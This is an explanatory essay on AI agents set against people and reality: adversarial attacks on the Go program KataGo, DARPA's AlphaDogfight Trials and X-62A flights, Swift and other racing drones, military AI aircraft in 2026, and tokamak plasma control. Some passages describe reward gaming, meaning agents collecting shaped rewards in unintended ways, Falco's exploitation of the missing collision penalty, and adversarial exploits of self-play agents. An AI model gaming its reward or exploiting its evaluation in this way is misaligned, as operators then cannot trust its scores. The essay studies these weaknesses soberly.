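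For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds training an adversary to beat KataGo and then training KataGo to beat the adversary. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's computing, won 81 per cent at 512 simulations but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder.

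For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than a convolutional network can. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks use local patterns to judge whether a group will survive, which might fail on large rings. The new program reached roughly the level of top human players, but lost 78 per cent of its games to an adversary using a version of the ring trick. The researchers now suspect that self-play itself is the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may rarely see the positions it misjudges.

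If they are right, training against more varied opponents should help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this in a two-player fighting game. Most agents trained this way were harder to exploit than one trained in a single-player setting, but a newly trained opponent eventually beat each of them more than half the time.

Self-play agents that have to cooperate can have a related problem. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an agent scored 240 when paired with itself but only 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. It had learned to rely on the two always moving clockwise around each other.

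Finding weaknesses also takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, describes a faster method that looks for situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an adversary. Faster searches would let developers train against many more attacks. Tseng and colleagues think this might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

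## Simulated air combat: the AlphaDogfight Trials, 2020

A dogfight is a fight between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other. Fighter pilots must master its basic manoeuvres before moving on to more complicated missions. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the US military, chose dogfighting as the first problem for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme through which it wants pilots to trust AI to fly the aircraft while they direct the wider battle. DARPA began with a contest held entirely in simulation, the AlphaDogfight Trials.

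Eight teams took part, ranging from Lockheed Martin to a firm of four people. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator, supplied practice opponents and ran the trials. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the events from the organisers' side. In November 2019 and January 2020, the teams' programs, or *agents*, fought agents that APL had written. In May 2020, the teams' agents fought each other. The last trial, on 18–20 August, ended with the winning agent fighting a human pilot.

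A program called ALPHA had already beaten an experienced pilot in a simulator in 2016. A company founded by Nicholas Ernest, a University of Cincinnati graduate, developed it. ALPHA used fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "the enemy is close" can be partly true, and improved its rules through a process modelled on evolution. Ernest called it "just a very high-tech controller for a very specific problem". According to DSIAC's *Genetic Fuzzy Tree AI Beats Tactical Experts in Combat Simulations* (2016), ALPHA ran on as little computing power as a $35 Raspberry Pi provides. WVXU, a Cincinnati radio station, reported that it shot down Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel, every time they fought. Lee was taking part in the research, so he was not an independent opponent.

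### The rules of the fight

The AlphaDogfight agents flew F-16s in JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls. They operated the throttle, rudder, roll and pitch controls, and could adjust them up to 50 times a second. Each fight was one against one, with guns only, and lasted at most five minutes. An aircraft lost if its "health" reached zero or if it went below 1,000 feet, a floor that pilots call the *hard deck*.

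The guns did not fire simulated bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide that extended from its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the damage per second at a distance of *d* feet as

(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

This is 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 0.8 at 1,000 feet. At 2,000 feet, the cone is only about 70 feet across, so an agent had to point its whole aircraft very accurately.

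### How the organisers trained their own agents

This scoring makes reinforcement learning difficult. An untrained agent flies more or less at random and hardly ever gets its opponent into the cone, so it receives almost no reward to learn from. DeMay and colleagues describe two main remedies.

*Reward shaping* means giving extra, more frequent rewards for behaviour that experts think leads to success, such as getting behind the opponent. The agent may collect these rewards in a way nobody intended, as the boat in Coast Runners did. Shaping also fixes part of the solution in advance, which can stop the agent from finding a better one.

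*Curriculum learning* means starting with an easier task and making it harder in stages. In air combat, an early stage could be shooting at an aircraft that flies straight and level. DeMay and colleagues think a well-designed curriculum can make reward shaping unnecessary, although someone still has to design the stages.

APL combined a curriculum with self-play. The agent fought a pool of frozen opponents, which were earlier versions of itself that had stopped learning. Once it won often enough, the training software added a frozen copy of it to the pool and moved the task one stage closer to the real fight. The software estimated each opponent's skill with Elo ratings and picked stronger ones more often, but it sometimes picked weaker ones to keep the opposition varied.

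### Lockheed Martin's agent

Lockheed's agent came second, and Pope and colleagues have published its design in detail. The agent had three separately trained policies for flying the aircraft and a fourth network, the *policy selector*, that chose among them ten times a second.

The rewards for the three flying policies show how much reward shaping can influence tactics. They depend on two angles. The *track angle*, θ, is the angle between the agent's nose and the direction to the opponent, so it is 0° when the agent points straight at the opponent. The *adverse angle* is 0° when the agent is directly behind the opponent and 180° when it is directly in front.

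The team trained the first policy to get behind the opponent and stay there. Part of its reward was approximately

- 1 − θ/180 when the agent was well behind the opponent
- −1 when the agent was well in front of it

Pointing straight at the opponent therefore earned 1 from behind but −1 from the front. For the other two policies, the team replaced this term with a penalty that depended only on θ. Those policies learned to attack from every side, including head-on. One was aggressive and took the most damaging shots even when they left it exposed, while the other tended to hold a safer position from which it could keep scoring.

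The selector's reward depended mainly on hits given and received, which kept it close to the contest's scoring. The selector took up to a week to train, and the flying policies took up to a month. The team used 30 opponents in addition to self-play, and had the agent spend more time on those that were difficult for it. In 300 test fights against three of Lockheed's own agents, the first version of the full system won 157 and lost 105. The version Lockheed entered in the final won 191 and lost 57.

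Two of the team's training choices seem to have backfired. Fights usually ended soon after the first hit, so the agent saw few examples of shooting. To give it more, the team multiplied both aircraft's health by ten during part of the training. They also left the opponent's remaining health out of the agent's inputs. In the final, the agent tended to break off its attack within 800 feet to prepare for the next pass, even when the opponent was almost out of health. Pope and colleagues suspect that these choices were the reason. Their agent scored 7 per cent more shots than the winner, but from further away, where each did less damage, and it lost 16–4.

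The team also found that the result of a fight could depend on the type of graphics processor running the agent. Given the same inputs, the same network produced outputs that differed by about a millionth between processor types. The agent made 50 decisions a second, and these differences built up until it lost some fights it would otherwise have won. The team responded by cutting off the extra decimal places in all the network's inputs and outputs. If rounding errors can change who wins in a simulator, the much larger differences between a simulator and a real aircraft could matter a great deal.

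### Heron Systems' agent

Falco, an agent built by Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, won the trials. Most of what is known about it comes from interviews. Brett Darcey, a vice president of Heron, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the team started with soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm that Lockheed used. When Falco stopped improving in early 2020, they switched to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in each round of training. Darcey described the reward as simple, based mainly on track angle and distance.

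Falco trained against a league of 102 agents, according to Aviation Week's article *DARPA*. The agents had different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Darcey compared the league to the one DeepMind used for AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II.

Falco's main tactic was to turn straight towards its opponent and shoot as the two aircraft approached each other. Nobody at Heron programmed this. Darcey thinks that as the agents got better at conventional manoeuvring, more of their fights ended in draws, because neither side could keep the other in its sights. The agents that started with a head-on shot won more often, and Heron kept the winners. Ben Bell, Falco's lead developer, said in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that if the agent estimated a 51 per cent chance of a kill as it approached,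 it would take the shot.

In a live question-and-answer session on YouTube, Bell said that Falco changed its controls about ten times a second, while most rivals seemed to change theirs about 50 times (Aviation Today, 2020). He thought the slower rate made Falco fly more smoothly and forced it to line up shots that would stay on target.

The figures for Falco's training do not agree. Darcey said it had the equivalent of 31 years of flight time. He also accepted a figure of four billion steps, which he thought lasted a tenth of a second each, but those steps would total less than 13 years. Aviation Week reported billions of dogfights, but 31 years is less than a billion seconds, so each fight would have lasted under a second. Falco more likely trained on millions of fights, or billions of much shorter steps. On any of these figures, it had far more practice than a person could get in a career.

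Bell said Heron planned to publish some details of the training later in 2020 (Breaking Defense, *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*). No paper as detailed as Lockheed's seems to have followed. The interviews don't include the exact reward formula or network design, so outsiders would struggle to rebuild Falco and test it. Shield AI (2021), a company that makes software for military aircraft, announced in July 2021 that it had bought Heron.

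### Five fights against a pilot

By the time Falco faced a person, it had 213 wins and 16 losses against other agents, a win rate of 93 per cent, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Darcey admitted that timing had helped. The pandemic delayed the final by four months, during which other teams caught up, and he was unsure that Falco would have won in June or July.

DARPA identified the pilot only by his call sign, Banger. He had graduated from the Air Force's highly selective weapons instructor course and had flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours. He sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset. Falco won all five fights, which took about ten minutes in total, and Banger scored no hits.

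Falco won the first four fights quickly, doing its damage as the aircraft closed on each other. DARPA did not allow agents to learn during the event, but Banger could, and he had watched Falco's earlier fights. In the fifth round he changed tactics, turning hard to get away from Falco's nose and taking the fight down towards the hard deck. The plan was sensible, because Heron's agents had hit the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials. Heron had worked on that problem before the final, however. Banger survived the opening passes for the first time, but Falco stayed above the hard deck and won again.

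It is unclear what Banger would have found with more attempts. The people who beat KataGo at Go used a trick discovered by a program trained to find its weaknesses, and five short fights gave him little chance to discover anything similar. DARPA planned to move the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada so other pilots could try, which would have been a much better test of whether Falco had such a weakness.

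Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent also won 5–0 against a pilot who had graduated from the weapons instructor course, although the organisers' account covers only Heron's match. Falco had beaten Lockheed's agent 16–4, so an agent evidently did not have to be the best in the contest to beat a pilot 5–0. Several agents may have become very good, or the conditions may have favoured any competent agent over a person.

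### What the agent knew and what the pilot saw

The simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed, orientation and rotation rate of both aircraft. A real aircraft has to estimate most of these values for its opponent from radar, cameras or the pilot's eyes, and the estimates can be late, wrong or missing.

APL tried to give Banger the same information. His headset showed the distance to the opponent, the closing speed, the difference in altitude and the health of both aircraft. An icon pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view. His view flashed red when he took damage and blue when he inflicted it. Current and former pilots helped design the display.

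Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) notes that the simulator could only partly give Banger the perfect information the agent had. He also had to look at the display, understand it and react, while Falco received the numbers directly. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that the hardest part of a dogfight is perceiving what the opponent is doing. Pilots watch for tiny changes in the direction of the other aircraft's lift, which reveal its next move. An agent that receives the opponent's exact roll angle and roll rate does not have to look for these changes.

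Banger had one advantage over a pilot in a real fight. The Next Web (2020) reported that he made simulated turns of up to 9g, nine times the force of gravity, in a chair that never moved. In a real F-16, those turns would have been exhausting. Bell still thought the headset put Banger at a disadvantage overall. Darcey agreed with critics that the agent had a great advantage, but said the point was to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously.

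The trials cannot show how much of Falco's margin came from perfect information, because every agent had it. Later work suggests that perfect information makes training considerably easier. In a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Greco (2026) trained agents for simulated air combat and found that partial information and more varied scenarios made them less stable and their success more dependent on the starting conditions of training and the details of the reward.

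### Head-on attacks and the missing gun

The scoring suited Falco's accuracy because an agent only had to point at its target to score. A real gun's shells take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim where the target will be, decide when to fire and avoid wasting ammunition. Bell acknowledged that the scoring saved Heron from having to train an agent to pull a trigger, for which there would have been very little data.

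Human pilots also rarely practise the kind of attack Falco relied on. Air Force training rules forbid them to pass within 500 feet of each other and limit the angle from which they may shoot, which rules out head-on shots. Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Banger said that following these rules builds habits, and that Falco exploited his reluctance to fly where he might hit something.

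DARPA could reasonably allow these attacks, because the training rules would not apply in a real war. But the 500-foot rule also matters in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris, and a head-on pass risks killing both pilots. Pope and colleagues list penalties in the contest rules for losing health and for going below the hard deck, but none for a collision. If there was none, a head-on charge was much less risky in the simulator than it would be in the air. Bell said that Heron could adjust the agent to put more weight on its own safety, but the trials did not show how well a more cautious Falco would have done.

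### How much five wins can show

If Falco's true chance of winning a fight is *p*, and the fights are independent, its chance of winning five in a row is *p*⁵. Two equally good opponents would produce a 5–0 win for Falco about once in 32 matches. The usual way to find a lower limit is to ask which value of *p* would give this result only 5 per cent of the time:

*p*⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

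We can therefore be 95 per cent confident that Falco's win rate was above about 55 per cent. The two-sided method, which gave a range of 28 to 99 per cent for AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, gives a lower limit of 48 per cent here. Falco's win rate was probably much higher than either limit, given how one-sided the fights were, but we cannot establish that from the score alone.

The calculation also treats the five fights as separate draws from the same distribution, which is not quite right because Banger was learning and Falco was not. A hundred more fights would give a better estimate of Falco's win rate against Banger under these rules, but little evidence about how it would do against other pilots. Showing that Falco was better than F-16 pilots in general would require testing it against many of them, preferably after they had practised head-on attacks in the simulator.

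### What the fights left out

DeMay and colleagues write that the trials showed AI agents "could surpass the performance of human experts". Pope and colleagues make a similar claim for Lockheed's agent. Both are true of the fights that took place, but a fighter pilot's job also includes many things that the simulation left out:

- finding and identifying other aircraft with imperfect sensors
- using missiles, and fighting at distances where the pilots can't see each other
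- working with other aircraft, and dealing with several enemies at once
- taking off and landing
- coping with physical strain and the danger of being killed
- following orders and deciding whether to attack at all

Darcey said Falco had no way to accept input from a person. He also expected problems if it fought alongside a human wingman, because it would act as if its partner would also attack head-on, which a person would not do. Tim Grayson, a DARPA director, called dogfighting a closed-world problem that suits AI, but thought machines were still a long way from managing a battle.

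The people who ran the trials were often more careful than the headlines. DeMay and colleagues list perfect information among the "unrealistic characteristics" of the wins. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said that the AI had consistently beaten a human pilot "in this limited environment". Justin Mock, a pilot who commentated for DARPA, called Falco's aim superhuman but did not consider the trials definitive. DARPA's acting deputy director, David Honey, was less cautious, saying in a speech opening the final event that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use.

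Banger admitted that he trusted the AI to make fine movements and achieve kills, and said that in a real war he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take the head-on shot for him. Javorsek told Fortune (2020) that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. ACE later tested AI agents in flight on the X-62A, a modified F-16.

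## From the simulator to real aircraft

The ACE programme moved from simulation to a real jet in December 2022, a little over two years after Falco's win. The jet was the X-62A, or VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers had modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), using the X-62A let the programme skip a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more.

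### The X-62A flights

Four developers supplied agents for ACE's first flights, including APL and Shield AI, which by then owned Heron Systems. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 AI flights between 1 and 16 December, split between ACE and AFRL's own project. ACE's agents practised dogfighting, while AFRL's practised fighting at distances where pilots can't see each other. The X-62A was actually flying, but its opponents and weapons were simulated.

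By September 2023 ACE had completed 21 test flights, and engineers had changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, as Kohler (2024) reported for the Air Force in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. That month the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with the two aircraft flying nose to nose. They came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a distance they would cover in just over a second if that was their closing speed.

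The organisers did not publish a winner. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* notes that the Defense Department had not told the outlet whether the agents beat the pilot. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely" in DARPA's work on crewed against uncrewed fighters, "with the way they structured the test". He did not say whether he meant flights or simulations. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, claimed in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that the company's AI pilot wins 99.9 per cent of its engagements. Nobody outside the company can check that number without knowing the opponents and the rules.

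The flights were meant to test whether the agents would stay within the aircraft's limits, avoid collisions and follow the rules for combat training, including where and when a pilot may fire. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said dogfighting was "the problem to solve" so that the team could start testing AI in the air. A dogfight is a demanding safety test because the aircraft is moving fast, close to another aircraft whose pilot may do something unexpected. A speaker in DARPA's video about the flights said there had been no violations of the training rules. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but did not have to during the dogfights.

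Those rules probably changed how the agents fought, because they forbid the head-on gun attacks that Falco had relied on. The 2023 flights therefore did not repeat the 2020 final in real aircraft.

ACE also tried to measure pilots' trust in the AI. At the University of Iowa, test pilots flew in L-29 training jets with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical responses, which could indicate whether they trusted it. Kendall showed trust more publicly in May 2024, when he rode in the X-62A as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour, as Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*. His ride showed that the Air Force was confident in its safety arrangements, but it did not test how well the agent fought.

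### What had to change for real flight

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, an agent that flew below the hard deck lost a fight, but the same mistake on the X-62A could have killed two people. Engineers therefore added "safety trips", software limits meant to keep the aircraft within its permitted range of manoeuvres and away from the ground and other aircraft, and to stop it from using weapons when it shouldn't. The statement that nobody used the safety switch applies only to the pilots on board during the dogfights. It doesn't show how often the automatic limits cut in.

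Johns Hopkins APL built a software layer that linked the agents to the X-62A, supplied the simulated weapons and monitored compliance with the training rules. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the jet, said in the video that agents could command it as if it were the simulated model.

According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a military test pilot, the X-62A work had not included real-world sensors, contested surroundings or uncooperative adversaries, so the agents did not yet have to cope with sensor errors. They presumably received cleaner information about the opponent, for example over a radio link. The 2023 flights therefore replaced the 2020 contest's simulated aircraft with a real one, but kept much of another main simplification, the agent's unusually good knowledge of where its opponent was.

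Even without sensor errors, the real jet did not behave exactly like the simulated one. ACE's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the first flights had no major problems but showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not describe these differences. The engineers handled them by changing the software almost daily. AFRL's team could fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours. AFRL credits the safety trips with making this possible, because they made a bad update less likely to endanger the aircraft.

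That approach suits a test aircraft with a pilot ready to take over. It would be harder to justify for an aircraft in service, because somebody has to certify that the software is safe. Colonel James Valpiani, who then led the test pilot school, said there was no civil or military route for certifying machine-learning agents for systems that an aircraft needs to fly safely.

### How Swift corrected its simulator

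Public accounts of the X-62A flights contain few measurements, so they can't show how much worse a policy performs in a real aircraft than in the simulator. Drone racing provides much better evidence. Pilots race small four-rotor aircraft through gates, wearing headsets that show the view from the drone's camera.

In 2019 a team from MAVLab, the drone laboratory at Delft University of Technology, won $1 million in the first professional racing season for AI-piloted drones. Fortune (2019) reported that its drone was still far from beating one of the best human pilots. Four years later, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) described Swift, a system that could beat champions.

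Swift first estimates its position by tracking how features in the camera image move and combining this with readings from a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. Small errors add up. To correct them, Swift uses a neural network to find the corners of the gates in the image, then calculates its position by comparing where the corners appear with a map of the track.

A *Kalman filter* then combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the more certain one. For a single distance, the rule is

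new estimate = *x* + *K*(*z* − *x*), where *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *x* is the position estimate from tracking movement and *z* is the one from the gate, while *P* and *R* are their variances, which measure their uncertainty. Suppose movement tracking puts the drone at 10 metres with a variance of 0.3, and the gate puts it at 10.4 metres with a variance of 0.1. Then *K* is 0.75 and the new estimate is 10.3 metres. Swift's filter applies the same principle to the accumulated error in three dimensions.

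The policy that flies the drone is a small network with two layers of 128 units. It receives 31 numbers, which describe the drone's position, velocity and orientation, the corners of the next gate, and its own previous command. It chooses the total thrust and the rate of rotation around three axes, the same commands that human pilots give. Kaufmann's team trained it in a simulator with PPO, the algorithm Heron had settled on for Falco. The reward at each step was

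progress + view + smoothness − crash

- *Progress* is proportional to how much closer the drone has come to the next gate.
- *View* is higher when the camera points at the next gate, because seeing the gate improves the position estimate.
- *Smoothness* favours gentle commands.
- *Crash* is 5 if the drone hits a gate or leaves the permitted area, and 0 otherwise.

Training took 100 million steps and 50 minutes on a single workstation. The team then flew the policy around the real track for about 50 seconds in total. During these flights, an external camera system gave the policy its exact position, while the team recorded what Swift's own sensors would have estimated. The recordings showed two kinds of error.

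The first difference was in perception. Swift's estimates of its position, velocity and orientation had partly random errors, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that could generate similar errors. The second was in the simulated physics. The real drone accelerated differently from the simulated one, but these differences were largely repeatable, so the simulator could correct each prediction using the five most similar moments in the recordings.

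The team added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. A second round of flying and retraining changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds, so most of the benefit came from the first 50 seconds of data.

Kaufmann and colleagues then compared Swift with three other methods in simulation, including a policy trained with randomly varied simulator settings. With perfect information and simplified physics, every method completed the track, and a conventional controller following a precalculated path was the fastest. With realistic sensor errors or realistic aerodynamics, none of the other three finished a lap. They improved when the team gave them the same model of sensor errors, but only Swift finished reliably.

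The fastest method under ideal conditions couldn't finish the course under realistic ones. The AlphaDogfight rankings may likewise be a poor predictor of which agents would do best in the air, because the simulator gave them perfect information.

A jet can't copy Swift's procedure exactly. Swift's drone weighed 870 grams and carried nobody, so a crash meant only some repairs. Its developers could also record every flight with an external camera system in a space of 30 by 30 by 8 metres, which is too small for an F-16 because the jet covers 30 metres in a fraction of a second.

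### Swift against three champions

Swift raced human pilots over three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise, and their drones had the same weight, shape and motors as Swift's.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, two-time MultiGP International Open World Cup champion | 7 | 4 |
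| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races, or 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 39 to 79 per cent, so the win count alone doesn't show that it was better than the champions. The lap times are stronger evidence that it was faster. Swift's best race was half a second quicker than any human's, and over hundreds of recorded laps its times were lower on average and varied less. Part of that difference reflects strategy, since the human pilots chose when to push for speed.

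Of Swift's ten losses, four came from hitting the other drone, four from hitting a gate, and only two from being slower. Swift had no information about its opponent, so it flew for the fastest expected time whether ahead or behind. A human pilot with a clear lead could slow down and avoid risks.

Swift and the human pilots each had advantages. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, while expert pilots take an average of 220. It could also measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. But the pilots' cameras took 120 images a second, while Swift's took 30.

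Swift depended heavily on conditions staying the same. Its simulator was corrected using data from the track it would race on, though the human pilots also practised there. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift's perception can fail if a change in lighting makes the track look different from how it did in training. Human pilots can usually cope with such changes. They can also carry on after a crash if the drone still works, which Swift had not been trained to do.

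### Abu Dhabi, 2025 and 2026

MAVLab returned in April 2025 and won the A2RL Drone Championship, an international competition in Abu Dhabi. Its drone beat 13 other autonomous drones and then human champions, according to MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*. Gulf News' *AI drone beats human pilot in Abu Dhabi’s $1 million prize* reported that the drone defeated three top pilots and, in the main AI race, completed two laps of a 170-metre course in 17 seconds.

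The win extended Swift's result to an organised competition with many entrants, whereas Swift's developers had set up their own races. The drone also saw the course through a single forward-facing camera, which Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship* compares to a human pilot's view. MAVLab's network sent commands straight to the motors, while Swift's sent its commands to a standard flight controller, which calculated what each motor should do.

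The following year, in January 2026, the human pilot Minchan Kim of South Korea beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) 5–4 in a best-of-nine final. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a release from the organisers, lists TII's drone as having the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at 12.032 seconds, ahead of MAVLab's 12.832. TII's drone lost the deciding race against Kim after clipping a gate.

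*Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), TII's own account of the defeat, describes much the same weaknesses that Swift had. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher at TII, said that the drone, unlike Kim, could not recover from a crash. Unfamiliar lighting could affect its camera, and disturbance from a drone flying nearby could affect its sensors and make it lose control. In a separate race with four autonomous drones, two hit gates almost immediately, a third went off course, and only one finished cleanly.

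Nine races are too few to establish whether Kim or the drone was better, and the 2025 and 2026 events had different pilots and drones. Still, the results since Swift suggest that the best autonomous drones can match champions for speed on a prepared course but are worse at dealing with the unexpected, which combat pilots face far more often than racing pilots do.

### AI on military aircraft in late 2026

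Reports of "AI-flown" aircraft can refer to three different functions:

- Routine flying, such as holding a height or following a route. Conventional autopilots do this using rules that engineers wrote.
- Learned manoeuvring, in which a trained policy decides how to turn, climb and accelerate in response to another aircraft.
- Weapons decisions, which include choosing a target and deciding whether to fire.

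Companies don't always make clear which of these a system learned to do. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, for example, describes the company as using reinforcement learning "where appropriate" in its X-62A work.

The clearest recent progress is in learned manoeuvring with real sensors. In April 2026 an agent flew the X-62A using data from an infrared sensor mounted on the aircraft and intercepted a T-38 training jet. The Air Force's account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, confirms the live sensor data and the interception. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights and notes that earlier AI testing relied on simulated target data.

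These tests began to address the gap in the 2023 flights, but only for the intercept, the part of a fight in which the agent flies to a position from which it could attack. Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* rightly calls the intercepts practice runs. Lockheed reports 27 intercepts but not how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown. The next phase of the upgrade will add a radar.

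The Air Force's VENOM programme is also converting six other F-16s so that AI agents can fly them. Test flights of the modified aircraft began in June 2026, and about a month later an agent took control while pilots monitored it from the cockpit, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026).

In Sweden, the German company Helsing has tested its AI agent, Centaur, on a Gripen E, a fighter built by Saab. Dagens PS's *Daniel Ek bakom hemlig AI-drönare* describes combat exercises over the Baltic Sea. In November 2026 Saab announced that it had flown its own agent on a Gripen E in practice fights beyond visual range (Airforce Technology, *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*). Saab said it had not needed a special experimental aircraft, which would make the Gripen flights closer to normal service than the X-62A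 flights.

Nearly everything known about Saab's agent comes from Saab. The company's announcement supports the claim that an agent controlled the aircraft, but it gives no scores or description of the opponents, so it is little evidence of how well the agent fought. Saab expects operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen* reports a more cautious view from Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, who said the harder question was how to turn successful flights into a dependable capability.

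Much of this work will probably be used in uncrewed combat aircraft. Kendall said that ACE's successes had contributed to his decision to go ahead with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an Air Force programme to buy large numbers of drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. By July 2026 the American company Anduril was producing autonomous combat aircraft in Ohio (Donaldson 2026, *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone*). Helsing plans to put Centaur on an uncrewed aircraft, the CA-1 Europa. In June 2026 Dagens PS reported that the strike version should fly in early 2027 and be ready for service in 2029. A production line is evidence that a customer wants the aircraft, but it doesn't show how much of the flying a learned policy will do.

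There is the least evidence about weapons decisions. ACE's agents used simulated weapons under rules people had written, and no agent is known to have fired a real weapon in the 2026 intercepts or the Gripen tests. According to TWZ, the US military insists that a person will always be somewhere in the decision process. Kendall has argued that people can supervise an AI in combat but will lose if they try to intervene, because a good pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and an AI needs a microsecond.

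Swift's measurements suggest that the second number is far too low for a complete system. A computer may do a single calculation in a microsecond, but Swift took 40 milliseconds to get from sensing to a command. That was still five or six times faster than an expert pilot. A jet could carry a faster computer than a racing drone, but there would still be delays from its sensors and from the aircraft's response to commands.

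## Plasma shape and position: the TCV tokamak, 2022

Like the AI agents that fly jets and racing drones, a policy for controlling fusion plasma is trained in a simulator and has to work on a real machine. Its performance is compared with that of the automatic controllers tokamaks already use, rather than that of a human champion.

Nuclear fusion, the process that powers stars, joins light atomic nuclei, such as those of hydrogen, and releases a great deal of energy. To produce it on Earth, researchers heat hydrogen into a plasma hotter than the core of the Sun. A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped machine that confines the plasma with magnetic fields. If the plasma touches the walls, it loses heat and may damage them.

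The 2022 experiments took place on TCV (Tokamak à Configuration Variable), a research tokamak at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind and EPFL's Swiss Plasma Center trained neural networks in simulation and then used them to control the real plasma.

### What the controller has to do

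The controller can change only the voltages on TCV's 19 magnetic control coils. With these it has to regulate three things:

- the electric current that flows through the plasma around the ring and helps to confine it
- the plasma's position in the chamber
- the plasma's shape, meaning the outline of its cross-section

Shape matters because a tall, narrow plasma holds its heat better than a round one. Physicists call the ratio of height to width the *elongation*. But an elongated plasma is vertically unstable. Coils above and below stretch the plasma by pulling on it. If it drifts upwards, the pull from above gets stronger and the pull from below gets weaker, so it drifts faster.

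A small displacement *z*₀ that nobody corrects grows with time *t* as

*z*(*t*) = *z*₀ e^(γ*t*)

where γ is the growth rate. For the most elongated plasma in the experiments, γ was about 1,400 per second, and the controller sent new commands every 0.1 milliseconds. Between two commands, an uncorrected displacement would grow by a factor of e^(1,400 × 0.0001) = e^0.14 ≈ 1.15, or about 15 per cent. It would double in (ln 2)/1,400 seconds, which is about half a millisecond. If it kept growing at this rate, a displacement of 1 millimetre would reach almost 7 centimetres within 3 milliseconds, in a chamber about 51 centimetres wide.

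### The conventional solution

According to *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Felici, 2022), engineers usually prepare for an experiment by calculating the coil currents and voltages that should produce the plasma they want. These values are the *feedforward* part of the control system. During the experiment, separate *feedback* loops measure how far the plasma is from its targets and adjust the coils to correct it.

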